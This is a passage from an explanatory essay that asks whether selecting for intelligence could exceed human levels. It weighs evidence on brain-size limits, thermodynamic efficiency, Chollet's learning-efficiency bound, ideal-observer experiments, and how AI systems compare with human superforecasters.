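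As with the long delay before farming, slow brain growth could look much like no growth. An increase of 900 cm³ over 100,000 generations averages 0.009 cm³ a generation, or only about 110 cm³ in 300,000 years. Brain volume varies by more than that among living people, and very few skulls are that old, so it is hard to show that growth stopped.

Neanderthals are evidence that a two-legged ape could give birth to babies whose brains would grow somewhat larger than ours, although Neanderthals also had heavier bodies. Brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence. Nelson cites a meta-analysis in which brain volume accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in intelligence between people. The wiring of our ancestors' brains could have kept improving long after brain size stopped increasing, and skulls would preserve almost no trace of it.

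### Why we are not smarter already

Another argument for a nearby peak is that natural selection should already have produced greater intelligence if it were better for us. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig raise this problem about drugs that are supposed to improve thinking. They answer that having more of a mental ability is often worse, for two reasons.

One is that many tasks call for a moderate amount of an ability. Imagine someone picking berries. Each bush gives less the longer the picker stays, and walking to the next one takes five seconds. If t seconds at a bush yield 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, the average yield per second, walking included, is:

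(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is greatest at about 2.9 seconds, at 0.104. A picker who leaves after one second gets 0.075, and one who stays at the same bush for ten seconds gets only 0.067. A drug that made everybody more persistent would therefore help people who give up too soon and harm those who already leave at the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite studies with this pattern. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers worse.

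The other reason is that improving one ability can damage another. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, had trouble recognising faces because he remembered each change of expression. If natural selection has already found the best balance between two traits, moving further towards either will lose more than it gains.

The berry example shows that persistence has a best level, but a more intelligent picker could persist at some tasks and give up on others. In the second argument, "best" means best for leaving descendants. Hills and Hertwig think a mind improved in every respect is extremely unlikely, but they do not claim that the human mind is optimal or beyond improvement.

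In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the objection into a test for any proposed improvement to humans, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone proposing an improvement must explain why humans have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of explanation.

A trait may have been more harmful to our ancestors than it would be to us. Extra brain growth before birth or in infancy would once have used scarce food and made birth more dangerous. Modern people have plenty of food and can have caesarean sections.

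People value other things besides leaving descendants. Mathematical talent may have added little to a hunter-gatherer's number of surviving children, so we can infer little from its present level about how much is possible. A breeder who selects for intelligence alone is relying mainly on this difference between what people value and what natural selection favors.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) describes three kinds of improvement that evolution could not reach. Some require things that living cells can't make, such as silicon chips. Others are blocked because a trait is at a local peak, where any small change makes it worse even if a larger change would make it better. The appendix may be an example. Having none might be better than having one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't gradually remove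 it. Still others have not had time to spread. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them.

The test also counts against some proposals. When none of the three answers applies, Bostrom and colleagues recommend suspecting a hidden drawback. A drug that lets people sleep less may have one, even if they can easily get the extra food they would need, because nobody fully understands what sleep is for.

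Natural selection would not have produced larger, better-fed brains even if they were possible. This greatly weakens the argument that we would already have such brains if they were worth having, but it doesn't show that they are possible. How much smarter they would be depends on the brain's wiring and the noise in its signals.

### Whether culture stopped the climb

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles (2024) places the peak of intelligence at the human level for a different reason. Miles argues that the need to keep groups stable limits intelligence in most animals, because cleverer animals are better at cheating one another. Language and shared ideas let humans escape this limit and live in groups of thousands or millions. But from then on, culture held groups together, and natural selection no longer rewarded greater intelligence. Miles thinks any other species that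 developed a civilisation would have stopped at the same point, and so expects aliens to have an average IQ of about 100.

Culture can create selection as well as remove it. For example, after people began to keep dairy animals, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread through many populations within 5,000 to 10,000 years. Selection would have stopped acting on intelligence only if the genes that affect it made no difference to how many children people have, and Miles does not show this. One civilised species is also very little evidence about where all the others would stop.

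Even if Miles is right, the argument applies only to natural evolution. A breeder selecting for intelligence would restore the selection that culture removed, so the population's intelligence could rise again. Miles also does not claim that machines must stop at the human level, and warns that researchers who develop AI by a process like evolution may produce intelligence without compassion.

### Whether the brain is close to the limits of physics

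Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computation uses. Erasing one bit of information gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy than such limits require. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the figure at no more than about ten times for a brain of its size.

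Cannell argues that a switch using the minimum possible energy would be useless, because random heat would flip it half the time. A usable switch needs about 5 to 50 times as much energy. Cannell treats a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another, as multiplying two quantities rather than just switching on and off. Cannell calculates that doing this as precisely as an 8-bit computer chip takes about 100,000 charged particles. For all the brain's synapses, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Sending signals along axons takes a similar amount, and Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts.

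This would also explain why neurons are so slow. A brain that ran a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts and overheat. Cannell infers that engineers will match the brain only after they have made most of the possible improvements to ordinary computer hardware, which would leave less room for a sudden leap past the brain.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes the physics, including the roughly fiftyfold increase in energy that Cannell allows for erasing a bit reliably. Cannell answered that Landauer and several later researchers support the increase. Other critics asked why a synapse needs to move so many particles. If a less precise synapse would work as well, the minimum energy is much lower and the brain is further from it.

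The difference between efficiency and ability matters more for the breeder's question. Even if no machine could do the brain's computations on much less than 10 watts, an engineer could supply a machine with 10 megawatts. Cannell's figures also take the brain's size as given, and a more compact machine with shorter wires could use less energy if it were kept cool.

Cannell's essay also does not consider how well the brain's learned methods suit its tasks. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* replied that the step to watch for is algorithms as capable as the brain's, rather than hardware as efficient as the brain's. A person uses far more energy than a pocket calculator to multiply two large numbers, because neurons are badly suited to the method taught at school. Measuring the energy used by each synapse does not capture this kind of waste.

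### Which limits apply to what

Some of these constraints apply to any computer. Erasing information produces heat, no signal can travel faster than light, and a network with more parts needs more connections or longer routes between them. But machines can use far more power and space than a brain can.

Brains made of neurons have further limits because axons are slow, ion channels open at random, and neurons depend on blood for oxygen and cooling. Better food and medicine would not remove these limits. Hofman estimates that they would stop a primate brain with the present design at 3,575 cm³.

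The width of the pelvis, the energy a mother can supply, the dangers of a long childhood and the hours spent finding food limit brain size only because a brain has to be born and raised. These limits, or the small advantage of extra intelligence in the wild, are the most likely reasons our brains stopped growing where they did, since the calculations about wiring put the best size at 2 to 2.6 times ours. A breeder with surgeons, plenty of food and some way to nourish a larger foetus could relax most of these limits. The case for a nearby biological limit is therefore much stronger for people living as our ancestors did than for the breeder's population.

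## The case that people already learn almost as efficiently as possible

In a social media post in March 2026, François Chollet compared people's ability to learn from each thing they see to a ball that is already nearly round. He thinks this ability is close to its upper bound. A larger skull or a richer blood supply would give a brain more resources, but might not help it learn more from each example. If Chollet is right, selection for intelligence alone could produce a population that thinks faster and remembers more than we do but needs almost as many examples to learn anything new.

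Chollet concedes that smart individuals are not quite at the bound, and that machines will gain from faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he considers these advantages separate from intelligence, and thinks people can already get most of them from tools such as notebooks and computers.

### Intelligence as a rate of conversion

The post relies on a definition of intelligence from Chollet's earlier paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues there that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a programmer can produce almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game and could have used the same ability to learn something else, whereas a chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

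The definition therefore measures how efficiently a system gains new skills. Leaving aside some weights and probabilities, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence, which is the average over all the tasks:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the behaviour that succeeds on the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in practice. It is zero if the test only repeats the practice. Built-in knowledge is the share of the solution that the system has before it starts. Experience includes only relevant information that is new to the learner. If one learner masters a lesson in ten steps and another needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the first and a hundred for the second.

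The upper bound comes from the formula's denominator, which adds the share of the solution that was built in to the share learned from experience. A learner who ends up with the whole solution without guessing must have got every part of it from one or the other, so the total is at least 1. It is more than 1 if the learner misses something and has to meet it again. Suppose two pupils reach the same skill at the same task, and both start with a fifth of the solution. One learns the other four-fifths at the first attempt, for a total of 1, the lowest possible without guessing. The other has to go over much of it again and totals 2, and so is half as intelligent on this task.

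The formula leaves out computation, time and energy. Chollet does not present it as the "one true" definition, and allows that others could include them. A machine that did a century of physics in an afternoon, using the same experiments as human physicists, would score no higher than they did. So Chollet's claim depends partly on what he chose to measure, and partly on the factual claim that people learn nearly all that their experience could teach them.

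### Twenty answers

A guessing game shows how such a bound works. One player picks a number from one to a million at random, and the other has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining numbers. Nineteen answers can distinguish at most 524,288 numbers and twenty can distinguish 1,048,576, so no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than twenty questions. A player who needs 25 questions could cut at most five of them, or a fifth, by becoming smarter, while a player who needs 200 could cut 180, or nine-tenths. The bound is the same for both players, so knowing it isn't enough to determine which of them people resemble.

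The best question in this game, "Is it above 500,000?", is also easy to find, unlike the best question in most real situations. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a version of the game Battleship in which players can ask questions about where the ships are. They note that planning several moves ahead under this kind of uncertainty is PSPACE-hard, so no known general method stays practical as the problems grow. To need fewer answers, a learner might have to spend thousands of years choosing each question.

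*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes a similar trade-off in solving the Rubik's cube. Twenty moves are enough to solve the cube from any position, but the fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50. The shortest solutions have so little pattern that storing them takes a gigantic table, whereas the human methods fit into a short booklet. The longer methods may be the best for human memory, but a mind that could hold the table would need fewer than half as many moves.

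Real learners also start with different expectations. Suppose the first player chooses one of a thousand favourite numbers half the time, and the second player knows which they are. The second player can first ask whether the number is a favourite. If it is, ten more questions are enough, and if it isn't, twenty more are. The average is 16, below the supposed minimum of 20. Chollet's formula excludes this saving because it comes from built-in knowledge. The breeder would still benefit, since a population born with better expectations about the world would learn faster than we do.

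The best expectations depend on the problem. Towell appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Human expectations suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps of toolmaking. Chollet's ball may therefore be round in the directions that evolution tested and flat in others. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those in worlds with no regularities, so one method could still be best for nearly all the problems in our universe.

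### Why people might be close to the bound

One argument that people learn almost as efficiently as possible comes from evolution. A Bayesian learner gives each possible rule a probability and uses the laws of probability to revise it as evidence comes in. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) offers a proof that this kind of learning gives the best possible fitness if the starting probabilities match those of the environment. It concludes that natural selection should have made our ability to learn languages nearly Bayesian. Such a learner could pick up most rules of a language from 6 to 12 examples.

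But the best possible learner may need more computation than a brain can supply, and selection can stop at a local peak well below the ideal. The argument is also stronger for language than for calculus, because every child has to learn language and no hunter-gatherer needed calculus.

People learn from much less data than today's machines. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Larger models need less data, but by the essay's calculation even an infinitely large model of the present kind would need only about ten times less.

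One objection is that evolution already trained the human brain. According to the essay, however, the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store what a trained model contains. Evolution may instead have supplied good rules for learning, which take up much less space.

These comparisons show that people learn much more efficiently than one kind of machine, but not that people are close to the best possible. If anything, the 50,000-fold gap between two systems that can both hold a conversation suggests that learning efficiency can vary enormously.

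### People against ideal learners

To measure how far people are from the bound, researchers must calculate what an ideal learner would do, which is possible only for small, artificial tasks. Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016), in *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, asked three volunteers to decide whether an image was patchy or striped. A mask covered the image, and a small hole opened in it wherever the volunteer looked. The researchers compared where the volunteers looked with the choices of a program that calculated, before each look, which spot would reveal the most about the pattern.

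One look by a volunteer gave about as much information as three looks at random places. But the volunteers needed 2.48 times as many looks as the program to gain the same information. Much of the difference came from imprecise vision, mistaken expectations about the patterns, and eye movements that missed their targets. When the researchers gave the program the same defects, the volunteers needed only 1.45 times as many looks, which made them about 70 percent efficient at choosing where to look.

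Yang and colleagues emphasise the 70 percent figure because they wanted to study the choice of where to look on its own. The volunteers' overall efficiency of only about 40 percent matters more to the breeder, because selection could also improve eyesight and expectations. The program planned only one look at a time, so one that planned further ahead might have beaten the volunteers by more.

Other experiments on vision give similar or higher figures. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites efficiencies of 50 percent for detecting symmetry and 83 percent, give or take 15, for noticing a slight increase in contrast. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision, so one would expect people to do best at it.

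Some comparisons are unfair to people because the ideal observer is given information they lack. In *Optimality of Human Contour Integration*, people had to find a line hidden among scattered edges. Random errors explained little of the gap between people's performance and the ideal observer's. Much more of the gap arose because the ideal observer was built with the exact method used to generate the lines, while people didn't know what kind of line to expect.

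*Why are the batteries in the microwave?* reports that most people who searched for objects in unlikely places did about as well as an ideal learner of those places. In the fifth session, the results of seven of the nine people favoured no difference from the ideal learner, but by an average factor of only 2.5. This is weak evidence, and a larger experiment might have found a gap.

*On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* reports that people fell short of ideal performance even when they had nothing to learn or remember. Experimenters gave them the relevant probabilities directly and asked them to estimate a target's position. People misjudged how reliable the clues were, read the probabilities imprecisely, had occasional lapses and chose partly at random.

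The Battleship experiment is closer to ordinary reasoning. Grand and colleagues had 42 people play in pairs on a 64-square board. One player could ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots, and the other, who could see the ships, answered the questions. A question is most informative when yes and no are equally likely. A perfectly reliable answer would then give one bit of information, but players sometimes answer wrongly, so the researchers put the maximum at 0.531 bits. People's questions averaged 0.351 bits, or 66 percent of the maximum. Questions from GPT-5, an AI model from 2025, averaged 0.470 bits, or 89 percent.

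The people also made poor use of the answers. They asked about eight questions a game and needed 28.3 shots, barely fewer than the 28.8 needed by a program that asked nothing and always fired at the square most likely to contain a ship. GPT-5 needed only 22.8 shots with about as many questions. The players were online volunteers who had about an hour with the game, so experts might do considerably better.

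Another result from this experiment weakens Chollet's distinction between intelligence and speed. A small model called Llama-4-Scout asked questions worth 0.242 bits on average. The researchers then had it propose up to ten questions at a time, tested them on simulated boards and used the most informative one. The average rose to 0.469 bits, so extra computation almost doubled what the model could learn from a single answer. If this is true more generally, a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast could also learn more efficiently, because it could consider more questions before asking one.

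In the experiments that measure overall efficiency, people score between about 40 and 83 percent. If they did as well at everything, a perfectly efficient learner would need 10 years to learn what takes people between 12 and 25. Chollet could fairly call that nearly optimal, at least towards the upper end of the range. But nobody has measured people's efficiency at learning a language or discovering a law of physics. Towell identifies the theoretical optimum for learning in general as Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data. No computer can run it, as with AIXI, so there is no ideal score to compare with a physicist's.

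*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a broader test, built by Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation. Players are given small puzzle games without instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. They score better the fewer actions they take. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this should allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI systems. The test uses human performance as its standard, so a machine that beat it would prove that people are below the bound, but a machine's failure would not prove that they are near it. Players can also think for as long as they like between actions, so a system could again substitute computation for experience.

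### Universal learners

A related view is that no higher kind of mind exists. The physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any mind could. Similarly, an ordinary laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. The argument is that brains gained this kind of universality somewhere between bees and humans, and that pen, paper and computers make up for whatever memory and speed people lack. On this view, a superintelligence would reach ideas sooner, but a patient person could eventually understand all of them.

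Even if this is true, the patient person could take an extremely long time. A chip running at two billion steps a second would finish a program of a million billion steps in about six days. Someone working through it on paper at one step a second would need more than 30 million years. Griffiths points out that a human life contains less than a million hours of experience, and that no one can copy what they have learned directly into another brain. Writing and teaching partly overcome these limits, though slowly, and have let people build sciences that no individual could have built alone.

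Universality also does not distinguish between people. A student who learns calculus in a month and one who needs twenty years are both universal learners, but a breeder could easily choose between them. Selection could keep widening such differences without producing a new kind of mind. Deutsch may therefore be right about what people can understand in principle, even if the breeder's population comes to learn far faster than we do.

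### What a notebook cannot do

Towell argues that external tools do not make up for a small working memory. A notebook can store 500 measurements, but its owner can still consider only about seven at a time, and some patterns do not appear in any group of seven.

Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of eight switches are up. Someone who tracks only seven switches will find no pattern, because the lamp is on half the time whatever positions those seven are in. A notebook is very useful once they know the rule, since anyone can count switches one by one, but it is much less help in discovering that there is a rule. A mind that could take in all eight switches at once might notice the rule directly.

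A computer could find the rule by testing many combinations, and Chollet would presumably count the computer as one of our tools. That seems fair for a simple statistics program, but AlphaFold is also a tool that people built, and according to Towell no human can follow the reasoning behind its predictions. If the results of such a system count towards human intelligence, so would those of a superintelligence that people built. Humans would then be near the peak by definition, and we could learn nothing about human brains from the claim.

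### A few kinds of judgement

A more cautious conjecture is that people are close to the maximum only in a few specialised abilities: finding patterns in very little data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and expressing them in language. This could explain why AI models have improved so much at mathematics without seeming much wiser in ordinary conversation, and why brilliant mathematicians give no better advice than anyone else about everyday choices such as where to have lunch.

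Towell draws the opposite lesson from intuition. A mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. On Towell's account, the unconscious part of the brain has found a pattern too complex for working memory, which the mechanic experiences as a feeling. A mind with more working memory might turn the feeling into a theory that it could test and teach to others, which would mean that good judgement still has room for improvement.

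Another explanation for the lunch example is that most nearby restaurants are about equally good. The mathematician's advice would then be ordinary even if people were very inefficient learners. A fairer test would give a person and a machine the same ten ratings by one diner and ask both to predict the eleventh. The conjecture would be supported if no machine could beat the person. If a machine won only after also seeing a million other diners' ratings, people might still be close to the limit of learning efficiency, but they would be well below the best possible performance.

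## The case that most real problems leave little room above human experts

Even a perfect learner could not predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many problems that matter to people are partly unpredictable in the same way. They think much of the error on these problems is irreducible and that trained people already come close to the limit. If so, a more intelligent mind would gain little, whether a breeder or an engineer had produced it.

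Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Chess rewards fast calculation, so a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest.

They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction is hard to test because researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into serious harm. One experiment had an AI system try to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Forecasting is easier to test, since most questions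 eventually get a clear answer.

### What a perfect forecaster scores

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines as (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and nothing anyone could find out would change that. A forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is:

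0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

One who says 60 percent expects:

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. When the true chance is 70 percent, a forecast of 60 percent adds only 0.01 to the error of 0.21 that remains even with perfect judgement. After a hundred independent events of this kind, a forecaster who always said 60 percent would still be ahead of one who always said 70 percent about 12 percent of the time.

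Professional forecasting may well leave little room above human experts. In a prediction market, people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The market is well-calibrated if events priced at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a test for AI forecasting systems, puts the possible advantage over a busy, well-calibrated market at only about 0.01 to 0.03.

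But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be far from the limit. Suppose half of the events that looked 70 percent likely really have a 95 percent chance and the other half have a 45 percent chance. A forecaster who can tell the two halves apart expects to score about 0.15 instead of 0.21. The first forecaster was perfectly calibrated, and the error looked irreducible only because that forecaster couldn't tell them apart. A score alone doesn't show how much error would remain for a forecaster who knew everything knowable.

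### Errors that double

Some outcomes are hard to predict even though nothing about them is random. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number before the decimal point, and repeat. If you start from 0.300, the eighth result is 0.8. If you start from 0.301, it is 0.056. Anyone with a calculator can apply the rule, so greater intelligence doesn't improve the prediction. Only a more precise starting number helps, and one a thousand times as precise delays the same error by just ten steps.

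This sensitivity to small errors is called chaos, and the atmosphere has it too. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, chaos makes weather forecasts no better than chance about 15 days ahead. Within that limit, satellites, faster computers and better models have added roughly a day of useful range per decade since about 1980, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Some of the error in a five-day forecast in 1980 was therefore reducible.

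The 15-day limit itself will be harder to extend. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in the detail of measurements extends forecasts by less than the one before.

People have also extended the apparent limit on how far ahead world events can be forecast. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, those with the best records in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. A researcher who had studied only regular forecasters might have concluded that nobody could predict events reliably that far ahead.

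### Facts that nobody has observed

In a 2026 essay that the blog Noahpinion quotes, the investor Clifford Sosin gives a different reason for expecting little from greater intelligence. He describes human knowledge as sparse facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. He argues that in coding, mathematics and most office work, sensible guesses about the gaps are usually right and people can check the answers, so a better reasoner does far better. But most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a sensible guess between two known facts can be badly wrong. Doctors who know what each of two drugs does may still have to give them together to find out what the combination does, however well they reason.

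In a column in News India Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a similar argument about time and money. A cure for cancer requires experiments on living bodies, which take years to respond. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where many of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent.

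Sosin is right that reasoning needs facts, but people often haven't used all the facts they have. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which had been on record for years, to work out where an unknown planet had to be. Observers in Berlin still had to look for it, and they found Neptune within a degree of that place.

Forecasters also overlook facts that are already written down. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, the forecaster Robert de Neufville describes an AI system from the startup Preseen that read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. For another question, it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, estimates that an AI system can do a week of human research in half an hour. Such a system can beat a person who had time to read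 only a tenth of the existing observations, even if it makes no new ones.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the closest thing to a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten professional forecasters with ten AI systems on 99 questions from early 2026. The questions were about elections, petrol prices, global temperatures and, in one case, whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by a certain date.

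Metaculus chose the AI systems by their results on other questions and combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the AI systems had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turned out to be yes, the score was 100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pros' probability), so a negative average means the Pros did better.

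*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the next season's results and lists those from earlier seasons. The last column below converts each average into the probability the AI team would have given an outcome that happened, if the Pros had given it 70 percent.

| Season | AI team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? | AI team's equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
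| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

In about a year, the AI systems went from clearly worse than the Pros to nearly level with them. The Pros were still slightly ahead in the summer, and four of them individually beat every AI system, but the difference between the teams was far too small to rule out luck. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the AI systems have not meaningfully outperformed the Pros.

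The evidence for their explanation is weaker. If trained people are close to the irreducible error, the AI team should stay roughly level with the Pros even as the systems improve. The gain of about one point between spring and summer is too small to show whether progress has stopped. The human standard may also be rising, because the Pros use AI themselves. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites an experiment in which an assistant built on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made people 24 to 28 percent more accurate, so at least those people were not near the limit without it.

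Results from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, are harder to interpret. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101, where lower is better. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, a system from the startup Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

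Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to extrapolate from the 2024 results and warns that such extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also mainly about teams, so a tie with individuals is weak evidence against it.

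Another difficulty is that an AI system can score well by copying market prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that had beaten the prices they were given.

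One would expect this if market prices were already close to the limit. But with 527 tests, a forecaster needs a large advantage or a very long record to stand out from those who were lucky, and *Foresight Arena* predicts advantages of at most a few hundredths. Systems that mostly copy the market price will also score about as well as the price, wherever the limit is.

Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as an example, but the latest comparison of election forecasts included no AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers 16 races. The day before the vote, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower scores are better. These figures count the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win, and the opposite result would widen the gap. If the superforecasters' advantage is real, the market had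 not reached the limit of how well these races could be predicted. But about two-fifths of the advantage came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52 percent chance and the market gave 43 percent, so a few thousand votes might have reversed much of the result.

AI systems have done better in open contests. In September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. The developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours on it. However, the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months.

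Mistakes that people and machines share are stronger evidence that room for improvement remains. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one in that time. Chance alone would produce errors in both directions, so a forecaster who understood AI better could probably have avoided some of these. But the errors may all have a single cause, which would make them one large mistake rather than several independent ones.

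### What a small advantage is worth

Even if forecasters can improve their Brier scores by only another hundredth of a point, that may be worth a great deal over many decisions. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the true chance is 70 percent. The market's expected Brier score is only 0.01 worse than that of a forecaster who knows the true chance. If a bettor with that knowledge stakes a quarter of their current money on each of a hundred such contracts in turn and wins 70, they end up with about 8.7 times their starting money before fees.

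Real markets offer some support for this. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped. Large bets also move the price, which shrinks the advantage. FutureSearch, another forecasting startup, made a more ordinary 6 percent on $100,000 between June and September.

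Small advantages add up outside betting too. Suppose a better diagnostician gets one more diagnosis in a hundred right. Narayanan and Kapoor could call that a slight improvement over human experts, but in a hospital system that makes a million diagnoses a year, 10,000 more patients would get the correct diagnosis.

Some fields also have no irreducible error of this kind. Chance and faulty instruments cannot affect whether a mathematical proof is valid. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and Sosin accepts that greater intelligence helps enormously in such fields. Progress in these fields can also reduce the error in others, as better mathematics has done for weather models.

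### Choosing what to measure

Sosin and Mukunda treat the supply of observations as a limit on what intelligence can do, but an intelligent person also chooses which observations to make. Suppose one of a hundred candidate drugs works and each trial takes a year. Testing them one at a time in random order would take 50.5 years on average. A chemist who could correctly narrow the list to ten would need 5.5 years on average, even though each trial would still take a year.

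Mukunda concedes that intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed, and one of the column's examples shows how much this can matter. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had realised that an aeroplane, like a bicycle, needs constant correction, and they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their better choices about what to test made up for having much less money. GPT-5's advantage in the Battleship experiment also began with more informative questions.

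How much time greater intelligence would save depends on how many observations a person would waste. Even a far better mind would save little time where experimenters already choose their experiments well, or where every step has to wait for a slow result.

None of these limits prevents a mind from being far more capable than ours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, although they doubt that AI will be more intelligent than people who use it. The breeder's population could surpass us in mathematics while its election forecasts barely improved. Election forecasts would also be a poor way to choose the parents. Luck would account for so much of the difference in scores that their heritability would be low, and each generation would gain little. A breeder would make faster progress by selecting on problems that don't involve luck, such as proofs.

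## The case that there is no single intelligence to select for

A breeder who chose parents by their skill at proofs would get a population that was good at proofs. Whether that population was also more intelligent would depend on how much proving theorems has in common with learning languages, planning a journey or reading faces. If these abilities have little in common, "select for intelligence alone" does not specify which ability to select for, and people could be near the peak in one ability and far below it in another.

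### Many abilities and no ladder

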